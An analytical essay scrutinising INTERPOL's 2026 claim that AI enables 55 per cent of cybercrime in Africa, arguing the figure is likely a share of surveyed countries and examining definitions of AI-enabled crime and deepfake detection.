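# INTERPOL's claim that AI enables 55 per cent of cybercrime in Africa

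## What INTERPOL reported and how the report was made

In a press release of 3 August, INTERPOL (2026) announced that artificial intelligence (AI) enables 55 per cent of reported cybercrime in Africa. The organisation, which links the police forces of 196 countries, added that losses from cybercrime on the continent had more than doubled since 2024, from 192 million to 484 million US dollars. Both figures come from INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), which is about 40 pages long, is dated June 2026 and covers 2025. Cybercrime here means crime against computers, such as locking a hospital's files for ransom, and ordinary crime committed through computers, such as e-mail fraud.

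INTERPOL's press release put the 55 per cent figure first, and that was the figure most widely repeated. The release also said that online scams were again the type of cybercrime that countries reported most. Of the countries INTERPOL surveyed, 72 per cent reported scam centres, where many people run organised online fraud, some of them under duress. TrendAI, a security company, counted about 600,000 detections of sextortion, which is demanding money or acts by threatening to release intimate images. Seventeen countries passed or amended cybercrime laws in 2025, and four operations that INTERPOL coordinated led to more than 1,500 arrests.

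The wording of the claim became stronger as it was repeated. INTERPOL wrote in its report that 55 per cent of cases involved AI "in some capacity". The headline of its press release has AI "linked to" more than half of cybercrime, and the sentence below it has AI "enabling" the crimes. A week later Semafor's *AI boosting cybercrime in Africa, warns Interpol* (2026) repeated "enabled". The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, used a stronger verb in OCCRP's *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million*, and the entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, OECD's *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa* (2026), has a stronger one still. A fraudster who has a chatbot correct the spelling of one e-mail has used AI in some capacity, but it would be wrong to say that AI drove the fraud. All these versions also treat the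 number as a share of crimes, when it appears to be a share of countries answering a survey question.

INTERPOL (2025) said much less about AI when it announced the previous edition in June 2025. It led with the finding that two-thirds of the African countries it surveyed said cybercrime made up a medium-to-high share of all their crime. AI came up twice in the announcement. Neal Jetton, INTERPOL's director of cybercrime, called "AI-driven fraud" an emerging danger, and INTERPOL also noted that the images used in sextortion can be generated by AI.

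### INTERPOL and its Africa desk

INTERPOL is an intergovernmental organisation, not a world police force. Its General Secretariat in Lyon maintains shared databases of names, fingerprints and stolen passports, and offers training, analysis and help with investigations. Each member country has a National Central Bureau, run by its own police officials, as the point of contact. National police forces carry out the investigations and make the arrests, including those that INTERPOL counts in its press releases.

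INTERPOL also does not publish international crime statistics. It used to publish them from figures sent by member countries, but its General Assembly ended the practice in Rio de Janeiro in September 2006. The resolution, INTERPOL's *Proposal to discontinue the production of crime statistics* (2006), explains that too few countries sent figures, and that the quality of those figures was too poor for the results to be accurate and reliable. Outside help had not solved these problems. The Assembly also expected that publishing the statistics would "create difficulties in the way they are used". It released member countries from the duty to send statistics for annual publication, so in 2026 INTERPOL had no running count of African cybercrime from which to calculate a percentage and had to ask for information.

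INTERPOL's Africa Cybercrime Operations Desk asked the questions and wrote the report. INTERPOL set up the desk with almost 3 million pounds of British funding over two years, to strengthen 49 African countries against cybercrime, and promised annual threat assessments from the start (INTERPOL, 2021). The desk carries out a programme called the African Joint Operation against Cybercrime (AFJOC). Cybil Portal's *AFJOC*, an entry in a public register of cybersecurity aid projects, lists the yearly assessment among the programme's main deliverables. According to INTERPOL's *AFJOC*, the programme's page on the organisation's website, the United Kingdom's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office funded the 2024 and 2025 phase, which had a budget of 2.68 million pounds. The same ministry paid for the 2026 report and also pays for a sister report on Asia and the South Pacific, for which INTERPOL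 drew on information from 18 countries.

Nothing suggests that the British government influenced the findings. But the desk has its own interest in the report, because it runs joint operations and training courses for African police, and the report ends by recommending more of both. That does not make the figures wrong. INTERPOL also states in a disclaimer on the second page that the report "has not been formally edited", does not necessarily reflect INTERPOL's views and comes without a warranty of any kind. Much of this is standard legal wording, but the statement about editing is less usual in a publication whose figures were reported around the world.

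### The survey

INTERPOL sent a questionnaire to 49 African member countries, and 36 of them answered, a response rate of 73 per cent. The answers came from police agencies, national cybersecurity units and judicial authorities. INTERPOL published the response rate for each region but not the number of countries that answered. Those numbers can be worked out because only one set of whole numbers fits the four regional percentages and adds up to 36.

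| Region | Response rate | Answers and countries asked (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Central Africa | 63% | 5 of 8 |
| East Africa | 56% | 5 of 9 |
| Southern Africa | 85% | 11 of 13 |
| West Africa | 94% | 15 of 16 |

The countries in the last column add up to 46, three short of the 49 that INTERPOL says it asked, and the report does not explain the difference. The uneven spread of answers across regions matters more. West and Southern Africa supplied 26 of the 36 answers. Central and East Africa supplied about five each, so if one country in either region changed its answer, that region's figure would move by about 20 percentage points.

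INTERPOL seems to have counted every country equally, so Seychelles, had it answered, would have counted as much as Nigeria. The 97 per cent of responding countries that reported mobile money fraud are 35 out of 36, and the 72 per cent with scam centres are 26 out of 36. The report does not include the questionnaire, so the exact wording of the questions is unknown, as is what kind of record, if any, officials consulted before answering. INTERPOL dates the answers to 2025, the year they describe, so some countries may have responded before the year was over.

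The 2025 edition had 43 respondents and treated Northern Africa as a separate region. The 2026 edition has four regions and no northern one. INTERPOL does not state that it left North Africa out, but the evidence suggests that it did. It surveyed 49 of its 54 African members, and Algeria, Egypt, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia would account for the other five. INTERPOL has recently grouped exactly these five with the Middle East in its work on cybercrime. All five took part in the operation described in its *201 arrests in first-of-its-kind cybercrime operation in MENA region* (2026).

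The data from companies have the same gap. A chart of weaknesses in computer systems lists 27 countries by name, none of them North African, and groups another 22 together, which again makes 49. Egypt is also missing from the 2026 chart of ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so that criminals can demand a ransom. A year earlier, INTERPOL had ranked Egypt second on the continent, with 12,281 detections. Its sudden absence is hard to explain unless nobody was counting detections there.

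"Africa" in the 55 per cent claim therefore very probably excludes the continent's five Mediterranean states, including Egypt and Algeria, two of its largest economies. The two editions are also hard to compare. Cybercrime made up more than 30 per cent of reported crime in West and East Africa in the 2025 edition, and in West and Southern Africa in the 2026 edition. Because only about five East African countries answered, the published figures cannot show whether crime shifted or different countries returned the form.

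### Three kinds of evidence

The report combines INTERPOL's survey with data from security companies, material from the press and other organisations' reports, and results from INTERPOL's own police operations. It presents these side by side, often in the same paragraph, although they measure different things.

The survey answers are officials' judgements. Some questions concern cases, meaning offences that the police have recorded or investigated, but INTERPOL received officials' estimates about the cases, not the case files. INTERPOL acknowledges this in places. It uses the label "perceived level" on the chart that compares cybercrime with all other crime and on the chart about scam centres.

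A detection is one event that a security company's software has flagged, such as an e-mail it blocked or a computer it found sending suspicious traffic. It is not a crime report or a victim. FortiGuard Labs, the research arm of the security company Fortinet, made 40.5 million detections in Cameroon of botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have hijacked. That is more than one for every inhabitant, so the number cannot be a count of people harmed or even of computers infected. Yet INTERPOL calls the 40.5 million "incidents" on one page of the report and "detections" on another. A company also detects more attacks in countries where it protects more machines.

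Besides Fortinet and TrendAI, the 2026 edition used data from Mastercard, a payments company; S2W, a threat-intelligence firm that follows the trade in stolen data on hidden websites; and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable systems. The 2025 edition used data from Bi.Zone, Group-IB, Kaspersky and Trend Micro. Most of the company figures in the two editions therefore come from different measurement systems, so comparing the two years' counts reveals little about any trend.

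The rest comes from open sources, and these vary a great deal in kind. Among the report's 85 footnotes are Microsoft's yearly report on digital defence, studies by firms that sell identity checks, newspaper articles and a few Facebook posts by African police bodies. INTERPOL states that it verified such reporting against police cases. It also states that the report deals exclusively with 2025, which is not quite so. One of the most striking figures in the chapter on AI, a sevenfold rise in deepfake incidents, comes from a company's report and concerns the period between the second and fourth quarters of 2024. (A deepfake is an image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, of a person doing or saying what they did not.)

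Mixing evidence in this way is normal in police intelligence work, and it helps where victims seldom report crimes. In the survey, 89 per cent of countries called underreporting a pervasive problem with ransomware. But INTERPOL also writes that checking the survey against company data served to "validate trends and eliminate reporting bias". The report does not describe how the check worked or identify any survey result that INTERPOL corrected because of it.

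### The argument

INTERPOL opens its chapter on AI by claiming that 2025 marked the "definitive transition" of AI from a supporting tool to "the core operational driver of cybercrime in Africa". The chapter mainly covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images, sound or computer code on request, such as chatbots and image generators. INTERPOL never sets out its reasoning step by step, but the report and the press release together contain the following argument.

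1. AI played some part in 55 per cent of cybercrime cases in Africa in 2025: "occasionally" in 47 per cent and "frequently" in 8 per cent.
2. Between 2024 and 2025 reported losses rose from 192 million to 484 million dollars, and the number of identified victims from 35,000 to 87,000.
3. The main causes of the rise were scams that made use of AI, the theft of login details, and automated social engineering, which means deceiving people, instead of breaking into systems, to obtain money, access or data.
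4. Therefore AI has become the core operational driver of cybercrime in Africa.

The argument's first two steps, about how common AI is in cybercrime and how much losses have grown, support its conclusion only if AI is causing the rise in harm. AI could be used in more than half of all cases and still add almost nothing to what criminals take. Losses could double because more people keep their money on their phones. (The loss figures appear to be totals from two police operations, which raises a separate question.)

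In the report, INTERPOL said the increase in victims from 35,000 to 87,000 was "driven primarily" by AI-facilitated scams and two other causes. In the press release, it used the same words about the money lost. The list of causes also doesn't fully support the conclusion about AI, since only one of the three mentions AI by name, and criminals were stealing passwords and automating their messages long before chatbots existed.

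INTERPOL also supports the thesis by describing how criminals use AI. It writes that AI now automates every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance of a target to extortion and evading the police, and lets unskilled offenders do what used to take expertise. This could be true even if the loss figures were worthless. INTERPOL bases it on examples: invented identities that pass a bank's checks, phishing messages (which pose as coming from a trusted sender) tailored to one recipient, and a deepfake video of a Ugandan public figure that promoted a fraudulent investment and cost its victims more than 2 million dollars.

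INTERPOL calls the 55 per cent "a dramatic increase from previous years", and OCCRP repeated the phrase. But the report contains no figure for any earlier year, which it would need to show an increase or a "transition".

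## What the 55 per cent counts

The 55 per cent on page 24 of INTERPOL's report is the sum of the 47 per cent of cases that involved AI "occasionally" and the 8 per cent that involved it "frequently". A chart on the same page sorts the survey answers into "frequently", "occasionally", "rarely", "never" and "not sure".

Those labels make much more sense as a national official's answers to a question such as "How often do you see AI in cybercrime cases?" than as descriptions of individual crimes. The offender in any one fraud either used AI or did not, and even a police officer who was unsure which would hardly record that a single stolen payment involved AI occasionally. If INTERPOL asked officials a question like that, the 47 and the 8 are percentages of countries.

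### Counting in thirty-sixths

Seventeen of 36 countries is 47.2 per cent and three of 36 is 8.3 per cent. Together they make 20 countries, or 55.6 per cent, which rounds to 56. INTERPOL presumably got 55 by adding the rounded figures, 47 and 8. If so, the 55 per cent means that officials in 20 of the 36 countries saw AI in cybercrime cases occasionally or frequently.

INTERPOL seems to have calculated nearly all its survey percentages out of 36 countries. Almost every survey percentage in the text matches a whole number of countries, whatever the text says it measures. Two matches alone could be luck, because a survey with 36 respondents can produce 37 of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100, and two percentages picked at random would both be among those 37 about one time in seven.

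| Figure | What INTERPOL describes it as | Countries out of 36 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | agencies without enough digital forensics tools | 34 |
| 83% | countries with a dedicated cybercrime law | 30 |
| 61% | countries that rate their legal framework satisfactory or better | 22 |
| 31% | countries that call for urgent legal reform | 11 |
| 22% | digital forensic units with a working knowledge of AI-driven threats | 8 |
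| 8% | intelligence analysts with advanced AI expertise | 3 |

Nothing in the report suggests that INTERPOL tested individual analysts or inspected forensic units. Presumably, three countries rated their analysts' expertise as advanced, and INTERPOL reported this as 8 per cent of intelligence analysts having advanced expertise. Both statements appear within two pages of the 55 per cent figure, and the same mistake would turn 20 countries into 55 per cent of cases.

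INTERPOL writes that 66 per cent of agencies reported that ransomware victims could not recover their files, but 24 of 36 is 66.7 per cent, which rounds to 67. Adding two rounded figures, such as 33 and 33, would give 66. This is also the simplest explanation for the 55 that should have been 56.

INTERPOL's announcements have also presented shares of countries as shares of crime. For the 2025 edition of the African report, INTERPOL asked officials how much of their country's crime was cybercrime. Onukwue (2025), in *Cybercrime threat rises in Africa as mobile banking grows*, reported that 60 per cent of respondents in West Africa, and more than 40 per cent in East Africa, put cybercrime at over 30 per cent of all crime. In its press release, INTERPOL stated as fact that cybercrime exceeded 30 per cent of all crime in both regions, although apparently fewer than half of the East African respondents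 held that view. Infosecurity Magazine's *Interpol Warns of Rapid Rise in Cybercrime on African Continent* repeated the press release's claim.

Both versions appeared in INTERPOL's June 2026 announcement of its report on Asia and the South Pacific. INTERPOL wrote in the subheading that cybercrime makes up over 30 per cent of all recorded crime across the region, but in the text underneath that more than half of the countries surveyed had reported a share of 30 per cent. These claims are different, because if the remaining countries stood at 5 per cent, the average for all the countries surveyed would be about 18 per cent.

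### The case for the literal reading

INTERPOL does write "cases" in both the text and the chart's title, and it has seen the answers. "Occasionally" could also conceivably describe a single case, since police might open one case against a gang that ran hundreds of frauds over a year and used AI in some of them.

The survey also produced at least one breakdown that is not a simple count of countries. A chart divides reported cases by type, with 17 per cent for online scams, 11 per cent for data breaches, and other slices that bring the total to 100. Four of its percentages (4, 5, 7 and 10) do not correspond to a whole number of countries out of 36. INTERPOL may have collected case totals for this chart, in which case it could have collected them for AI as well. Or it may have let each country tick several types of crime and then counted the ticks, which would also give slices that add up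 to 100. The report does not explain which method it used.

To calculate a true share of cases, INTERPOL would have needed the number of cases in each country and a judgement about AI's role in each case. It publishes neither. Judging every case would also have taken a lot of work. By INTERPOL's account, only 17 per cent of countries (six of 36) have a cybercrime unit of more than 100 people, and many units have fewer than 10. A unit that small seems unlikely to have reviewed a year of files to answer one item in a questionnaire, and answers such as "rarely" and "occasionally" would make little sense as labels for individual files.

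The country reading is therefore an inference, though a well-supported one. The wording of the question would settle it, but the questionnaire is not known to be public. The number of countries behind each bar of the chart, or a one-sentence explanation from INTERPOL's Africa desk, would be nearly as conclusive. INTERPOL's press release gives no explanation of how the desk arrived at the figure, and no later clarification is known.

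### What share of crimes it could mean

If the country reading is right, almost any share of the crimes could have involved AI. An invented example can show this, with 1,000 cybercrime cases in each of the 36 countries and two sets of assumptions about how often those cases involve AI.

| Answer | Countries | Cases | AI cases, low assumptions | AI cases, high assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequently | 3 | 3,000 | 1,200 (40%) | 2,700 (90%) |
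| Occasionally | 17 | 17,000 | 850 (5%) | 10,200 (60%) |
| Rarely, never or not sure | 16 | 16,000 | 160 (1%) | 4,800 (30%) |
| All answers | 36 | 36,000 | 2,210 (6%) | 17,700 (49%) |

AI would play a part in about 6 per cent of cases under the low assumptions and about 49 per cent under the high ones, but both would produce the same survey result.

The high assumptions do stretch the words. An official who saw AI in six cases out of ten would probably not call that occasional, and 30 per cent is a lot for a group that may include countries answering "never". With more ordinary meanings, say 90 per cent for "frequently", 30 for "occasionally" and 10 for the rest, AI would figure in 26 per cent of cases. On the other hand, some of the 16 countries in the last group answered "not sure", and INTERPOL does not state how many. AI could be common in those countries without the police knowing it.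 (How well police can recognise AI in a case is a separate difficulty, and it affects all five answers.)

For the literal claim to be true in this example, 55 per cent of the 36,000 cases, or 19,800, would have to involve AI. Even if AI were involved in every case in the three "frequent" countries and in 1 per cent of cases in the last group, it would also have to be involved in 98 per cent of cases in the 17 countries that chose "occasionally".

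Countries have different numbers of cases, which widens the range further. Under the same low assumptions, the overall share rises from 6 to 21 per cent if the three "frequent" countries are large ones with 10,000 cases each, and falls to 3 per cent if they are small ones with 100 each. The true share could be 55 per cent if the three countries account for about three-fifths of all cases on the continent and AI is involved in nine out of ten of those. INTERPOL does not name the three, so nobody outside the organisation can tell whether they include South Africa or Nigeria.

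The number is easier to defend as a share of countries, but it is still not firm. Each country that replied is worth almost three percentage points. If two of the 20 countries had ticked "rarely" instead, the total would have been exactly half, and INTERPOL could not have put "more than half" in its headline. Thirteen of the 49 countries that INTERPOL asked did not reply. The share among all 49 could be from 41 per cent, if none of the 13 would have chosen one of the top two answers, to 67 per cent, if all of them would have.

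In one respect the 55 per cent is too low. INTERPOL describes it as the cases that involved AI "in some capacity", but left out the "rarely" answers, even though the countries that gave them have also had such cases. If the aim was to find out how many countries had encountered AI-enabled cybercrime at all, INTERPOL should have included those answers, and the result would probably have been higher than 55 per cent.

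### The 72 per cent with scam centres

When INTERPOL asked countries to what extent scam centres were present, it did include the weakest answer in the results, which it published as a chart with six slices.

| Perceived presence of scam centres | Share | Countries out of 36 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely present | 8% | 3 |
| Very present | 17% | 6 |
| Moderately present | 33% | 12 |
| Slightly present | 14% | 5 |
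| Not present at all | 17% | 6 |
| No information | 11% | 4 |

The 72 per cent is the sum of the top four rows, or 26 countries. It includes countries where officials believe scam centres are slightly present as well as those where they believe them to be extremely present. Nine countries, a quarter of those that answered, chose "very" or "extremely". If INTERPOL had dropped the lowest positive answer, as it did for AI, the figure would have been 58 per cent. If it had instead left out the four countries that had no information, the figure would have been 81 per cent. None of these totals is wrong, but the same press release gives both the 55 and the 72 per cent, which use different rules about which answers to add up.

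INTERPOL correctly described the 72 per cent in its press release as a share of surveyed countries. Because that question was nearly identical to the one about AI, the release's treatment of AI looks more like carelessness than a deliberate effort to inflate a number. The body of the report, though, refers to "72 per cent of African countries", which is too broad for a survey that 36 countries answered.

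INTERPOL also reports in its press release that scam centres are most concentrated in Southern and West Africa. Those regions supplied most of the survey answers, so they would contain most of the countries reporting scam centres even if the centres were spread evenly. INTERPOL does not say whether it allowed for this. A count of countries also cannot show how many scam centres there are or how much money they take.

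### The increase from previous years

INTERPOL gives no earlier figure to support its claim of a dramatic increase. It does give one for cooperation between police and companies, where 44 per cent of countries reported some or significant improvement, "down from 89 per cent in prior assessments". The lack of an earlier figure for AI suggests, but does not prove, that previous surveys did not include the question in a comparable form.

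Press coverage of the 2025 edition suggests the same. Onukwue's article gave percentages from that survey for the level of cybercrime. Its only material on AI was a company's figure on deepfake videos and INTERPOL's remark that criminals' strategic use of AI was making attacks more sophisticated.

An earlier figure would have been hard to use in any case, because the group of countries that answered had changed. The fall from 89 to 44 per cent on cooperation with companies shows how far the survey's results can move. Progress with companies may have stalled in half of Africa, but it is at least as likely that different officials answered or that INTERPOL worded the question differently. A change of that size in the answers about AI would raise the same doubt. Officials had also heard far more about AI by 2025, and might have given a higher answer for that reason alone.

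Criminals in Africa probably used AI more in 2025 than in 2024, but there is no measure of how much more. The survey fits poorly with the claim that AI has become "the core operational driver" of cybercrime on the continent. If the survey's figures count countries, three of the 36 reported seeing AI frequently, and the other 33 either saw it less often or could not tell.

### From the press release to the headlines

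Journalists who relied on the press release had little chance of noticing any of this, because INTERPOL left out the words "occasionally" and "frequently", which suggested that the figure might not be a share of crimes. Without those words, the claim reads like a count from police records.

Many outlets replaced INTERPOL's "enabling" with a stronger verb. Babalola (2026) wrote in *How AI is fuelling cybercrime surge in Nigeria*, published in the Nigerian newspaper The Sun, that AI was "driving" 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa. The Rio Times used the same verb in the headline of an article by Diarra (2026), *AI Now Drives 55% of Cybercrime in Africa, INTERPOL Finds*. AI enables a crime if it makes the crime possible or easier, but "driving" implies that AI is the reason the crime happens. The officials who ticked "occasionally" did not say that AI was the reason.

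The thing being counted also changed when Coté (2026), in *Cybercriminalité en Afrique* on the French-language site Africa Presse, called AI the engine ("moteur") of 55 per cent of attacks. Attacks far outnumber reported crimes because most fail or go unreported, and security companies detect millions of them. Babalola's headline applied the figure only to Nigeria, for which INTERPOL published no figure on AI. If the 55 per cent is a share of countries, Nigeria could supply at most one of the 36 answers.

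The trade press made the number sound like an official statistic. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* reported that "AI-driven cybercrime" accounts for 55 per cent of all reported digital crime. That wording implies that AI-driven crimes were counted as a separate category, but the survey answers ranged from never to frequently. The magazine also described the data as coming from INTERPOL's "36 member countries on the continent", which hides the gaps in the survey, because 36 is only the number of countries that returned the questionnaire.

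Some coverage changed even the number. JURIST's *INTERPOL report finds AI linked to over half of cybercrime in Africa* (2026), from a legal news service, said AI drove "over 55 percent" of cybercrime. Small Wars Journal's *Interpol Releases Report on AI Cybercrime in Africa* (2026) said AI enabled "up to 55%". Twenty countries out of 36 is 55.6 per cent, so "over 55" is correct, though surely by accident.

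ITWeb Africa's *AI transforms Africa’s cybercrime economy* came closer than most. It said that AI enabled 55 per cent of the cybercrimes "reported by surveyed African countries", which at least tells readers that the figure comes from a survey, though it still presents the figure as a share of crimes. The OECD's headline describes AI as driving the crimes, but a summary below it, labelled "AI generated", uses the milder "linked to".

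## What makes a crime AI-enabled

INTERPOL never defines what counts as involving AI "in some capacity". The phrase covers a fraud that used AI to clone a bank manager's voice as well as one that used it only to correct a spelling mistake. It might also cover a fraud that advertised AI without using it, if the official filling in the questionnaire counted it. Two officials with identical caseloads could therefore have answered the question behind the 55 per cent differently.

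*Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) sets out an established distinction in criminology between cyber-dependent crimes, which cannot occur without digital technology, and cyber-enabled crimes, which are traditional crimes that digital technology makes easier. For example, people committed fraud long before e-mail, and e-mail helped them commit more of it. "Enabled" is the weaker term in this distinction, but a reader of INTERPOL's press release could easily take "enabling" to mean that the crimes would have been impossible without AI.

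According to *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), King and colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence crime" in 2020 for the use of AI for unlawful purposes, and a year later Hayward and Maas divided it into crimes with AI, against AI and by AI. A crime against AI exploits a weakness in an AI system, for example by tricking a company's chatbot into revealing customer data. INTERPOL writes almost entirely about crimes with AI. The broadest workable definition of AI-enabled cybercrime is cybercrime in which the offender used an AI system at some stage, but this definition covers very different crimes.

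### Four degrees of AI use

AI is incidental to a crime when a chatbot translates or corrects a message that would have worked anyway. It plays a larger part when it produces the deception, such as a daughter's cloned voice asking for money or a fake video of a minister recommending an investment.

AI is a necessary means if the crime would have failed without it. Suppose a bank identifies telephone customers by voice. A fraudster who sounds nothing like a customer would need an AI clone of that customer's voice to pass the check and steal the money.

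Finally, AI can act as an agent, carrying out steps itself. It might pick the targets, write to them, read their replies and decide what to do next, while a person supplies little more than the goal. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis, describes a scenario in which a user asks an AI agent to help rob a bank. The agent draws up the plan, works out how many human helpers it needs and assigns them the physical tasks. The helpers may not know they are taking part in a robbery. INTERPOL's report includes a TrendAI diagram of a criminal system with separate agents for reconnaissance, phishing and fraud, but its chapter on AI describes no African case in which criminals used such a system.

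Three of the four degrees describe what the AI did, while necessity concerns whether the crime could have been committed without it, so the four do not form a single scale. An AI agent may run an entire fraud that a patient person could have run by hand. Translation is incidental in most frauds, but it may be necessary for an offender who shares no language with the victim.

### Four hard cases

The table applies each degree, used as a definition, to a case that is difficult to classify.

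| Case | Any use of AI | AI produced the deception | AI was necessary | AI acted as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud e-mail corrected by a chatbot | Yes | No | Seldom | No |
| Ponzi scheme that advertises AI trading | Only if the promoters also used AI | Only if AI made the advertising | Unlikely | No |
| Threat to release a deepfake that does not exist | Only if AI helped write the threat | No | Unlikely | No |
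| Scanning tool with some machine learning | Yes | No | Seldom | Depends on what the tool decides |

The corrected e-mail counts as AI-enabled crime only if any use of AI is enough. Under that rule, the share of AI-enabled crime will keep rising even if criminals change nothing, because phones and e-mail programs increasingly have AI built in to correct and translate text. The chatbot's records may still help the police. If a suspect asked for help wording a false invoice, the conversation connects the suspect to the invoice, even if the corrections contributed little to the fraud.

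Crypto Bridge Exchange (CBEX) was an investment platform in Nigeria that promised to double customers' money in 30 days through an AI-powered trading bot. TechCabal's *I just want my $22,000 back* reports that its advertising said customers needed no trading skills. Journalists called it a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. TechCabal's *'CBEX' promised to double Nigerians' money* says that CBEX started in Nigeria in July 2024 and that the first reports of failed withdrawals came on 10 April 2025. By 15 April its collapse was widely known. CBEX then invited customers to pay a "verification" fee of 100 or 200 dollars to unlock 1,000 or 2,000 dollars of their own money.

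Nigeria's Securities and Exchange Commission (2025), in *CBEX(Crypto Bridge Exchange)*, stated that it had never registered the platform, which had used promotion to falsely appear legitimate. Nigeria's Economic and Financial Crimes Commission (EFCC) alleged a fraud of more than $1 billion when it asked a court for permission to detain six promoters, as reported in Channels TV's *Court Approves Arrest, Detention Of Six CBEX Promoters* (2025). The headline figure for losses in Condia's *CBEX Ponzi investment platform collapses, leaving investors $12 million poorer* (2025) is far lower, at $12 million.

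None of these accounts shows that the trading bot existed. If it did not exist, and the promoters used no AI elsewhere, CBEX was a fraud that claimed to use AI, not an AI-enabled one. INTERPOL mentions CBEX for falsely claiming to hold a US licence, not for the bot. In the same sentence, it describes two other schemes, Optcoin and AfriQuantumX, whose promoters used deepfake videos of national leaders to advertise fake AI trading platforms, so AI did produce part of the deception. An official recalling a year of investment fraud could easily put all three under "AI".

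The distinction hardly matters to the court trying the CBEX case. EFCC (2025) announced that it had brought two men before the Federal High Court in Abuja on three counts. The count it quoted alleges that they invited deposits without the securities regulator's written consent, promising a return of up to 88 per cent. Prosecutors can prove that without establishing anything about AI. Peoples Gazette reported that the same judge later remanded a third suspect in custody until a bail ruling due on 25 July 2025.

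A blackmailer who threatens to publish a deepfake, but has not made one, may have used no AI. The threat works because the victim knows how easily someone could make such a picture. Where the law punishes the threat and the demand for money, a court can convict whether or not the file exists. Its existence still matters a great deal to the victim and the police, because a file that exists may already be circulating and they would need to get it taken down. A count of sextortion cases "involving deepfakes" that combines cases with and without a file is a poor measure of how many images criminals are making.

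The scanning tool comes from INTERPOL's chapter on ransomware. FortiGuard Labs found criminals using automated tools that check tens of thousands of systems per second and use machine learning, software that infers rules from examples, to find weaknesses. Attackers scanned networks automatically long before they added machine learning, and much of the speed would therefore remain without it. The word "agent" fits a program that reads the results and chooses how to break in better than it fits a scanner that works through a list of addresses. The scanner also carries out steps by itself, but using the word that broadly would make it useless. The victim's records would show only incoming connections, which rarely reveal what kind of software made them.

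The OECD's monitor of AI incidents uses a definition broad enough to classify the news of INTERPOL's report as an "AI Incident". Its explanation, which is marked as AI-generated, is that the harms are "directly linked to the use and misuse of AI systems". This single incident covers a year of varied crimes in dozens of countries, with no indication of what AI did in any of them.

### Would it have happened without AI?

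A stricter approach is to ask whether the crime would have happened, or cost as much, without AI. AI's contribution is the actual loss minus the loss that would have occurred without it. If a fraud took 10,000 dollars but would have taken 8,000 without AI, AI added 2,000. Attributing the whole 10,000 to AI would overstate its effect fivefold.

Nobody observes the 8,000, so an investigator has to estimate it from what the offender could have done without AI, such as buying a ready-made script or paying a translator. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) is a useful starting point because its scenarios take into account how much technical skill the offender would need without AI, and it tests each of three kinds of fraud with three types of offender. The estimate can differ between offenders who commit the same crime. A beginner might be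 unable to keep up a romance scam in good English without a chatbot, while an experienced gang would only save time by using one.

When AI lets a gang commit more crimes, testing whether AI was necessary can give a sensible answer for the gang as a whole but a misleading one for each case. Suppose a gang sends 10,000 messages with a chatbot's help but could have written only 1,000 by hand, and one recipient in a hundred pays. The gang gets 100 victims instead of 10, so AI accounts for 90 of them. But the gang could have written any one of the messages by hand, so a detective who applies the test case by case might conclude every time that AI was unnecessary. Nobody could identify the 90 victims who would otherwise have escaped.

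"Without AI" is also ambiguous, because it can mean without the offender's own use of AI or in a world where AI doesn't exist. A blackmailer who threatens to release a deepfake may not have used AI, but the threat would frighten few people if image generators didn't exist. The ambiguity also applies to CBEX, whose promoters profited from the public's belief in AI but might otherwise have advertised another fashionable technology. For police records, it makes more sense to consider the offender's own use, because an investigator can at least look for evidence of it.

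### How an investigator could find out

The best evidence of AI use is usually on the suspect's devices and accounts. Chat histories, saved image-generator prompts and recordings used to clone a voice can reveal even incidental use, which may leave no trace in the message the victim received. But police need a suspect first, and in many online frauds they never identify one.

AI companies may hold records of who used an account and what the user asked for. Sometimes a company notices the misuse itself, as Anthropic did with an espionage campaign cited in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. Otherwise police must work out which company's system the offender used and find a legal way to request the records. INTERPOL reports that African police lack clear, lawful channels for requesting data even from Meta and TikTok. Some offenders will have left no company records, because they can download a model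 and run it on their own machines. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made 1,626 fake clips this way on three graphics processors for *DF26*, a test of video recognition.

Suspects can explain what they used AI for, and perhaps whether they could have committed the crime without it, but they also have reasons to mislead investigators. Someone accused of writing thousands of fraudulent messages may blame the software, while another suspect may deny using AI to keep investigators from finding an account that contains more evidence.

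Forensic analysis of the material helps mainly when AI produced the deception, and only if a copy survives. Victims seldom record phone calls, so after a call with a cloned voice the police may have only the victim's memory. Some cameras and image generators attach a signed record of a file's origin, using a standard called C2PA Content Credentials. This record can support a finding, but its absence proves little because offenders can remove it or use tools that never add it.

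### How well people and software recognise AI-made material

Officers without any of this evidence have to rely on their eyes and ears, and INTERPOL acknowledges that most frontline officers have no training in recognising AI-generated content. Three studies from 2026 tested how well ordinary people recognise it. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 players of an online listening game made 35,532 judgements of voice recordings. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) showed 136 people photographs like those submitted in civil disputes, such as pictures of dented cars and receipts. Shykula and colleagues had volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judge silent five-second videos of people speaking.

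| Material | Fakes recognised | Genuine items recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Voice recordings (Müller and Choong) | 71.2% | 64.1% |
| Evidence photographs (Tan and colleagues) | 65.4% | 64.2% |
| Videos of speakers (Shykula and colleagues) | 52.6% | 76.0% |

The right-hand column matters as much for police work as the left, because an officer who mistakes genuine evidence for a fake could discard it or wrongly add a case to the AI statistics. Müller and Choong compared their results with a similar game from 2021, in which players had recognised 72.9 per cent of fakes and 72.7 per cent of genuine recordings. Players in 2026 were almost as good at spotting fakes but much more likely to distrust real speech. In the photograph study, people called 51.3 per cent of genuine receipts fake.

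The averages also hide large differences between generators, and fraudsters can choose the better ones. People recognised 93.0 per cent of the images from the weakest image generator that Tan and colleagues tested as AI-generated, but only 48.5 per cent of those from the strongest.

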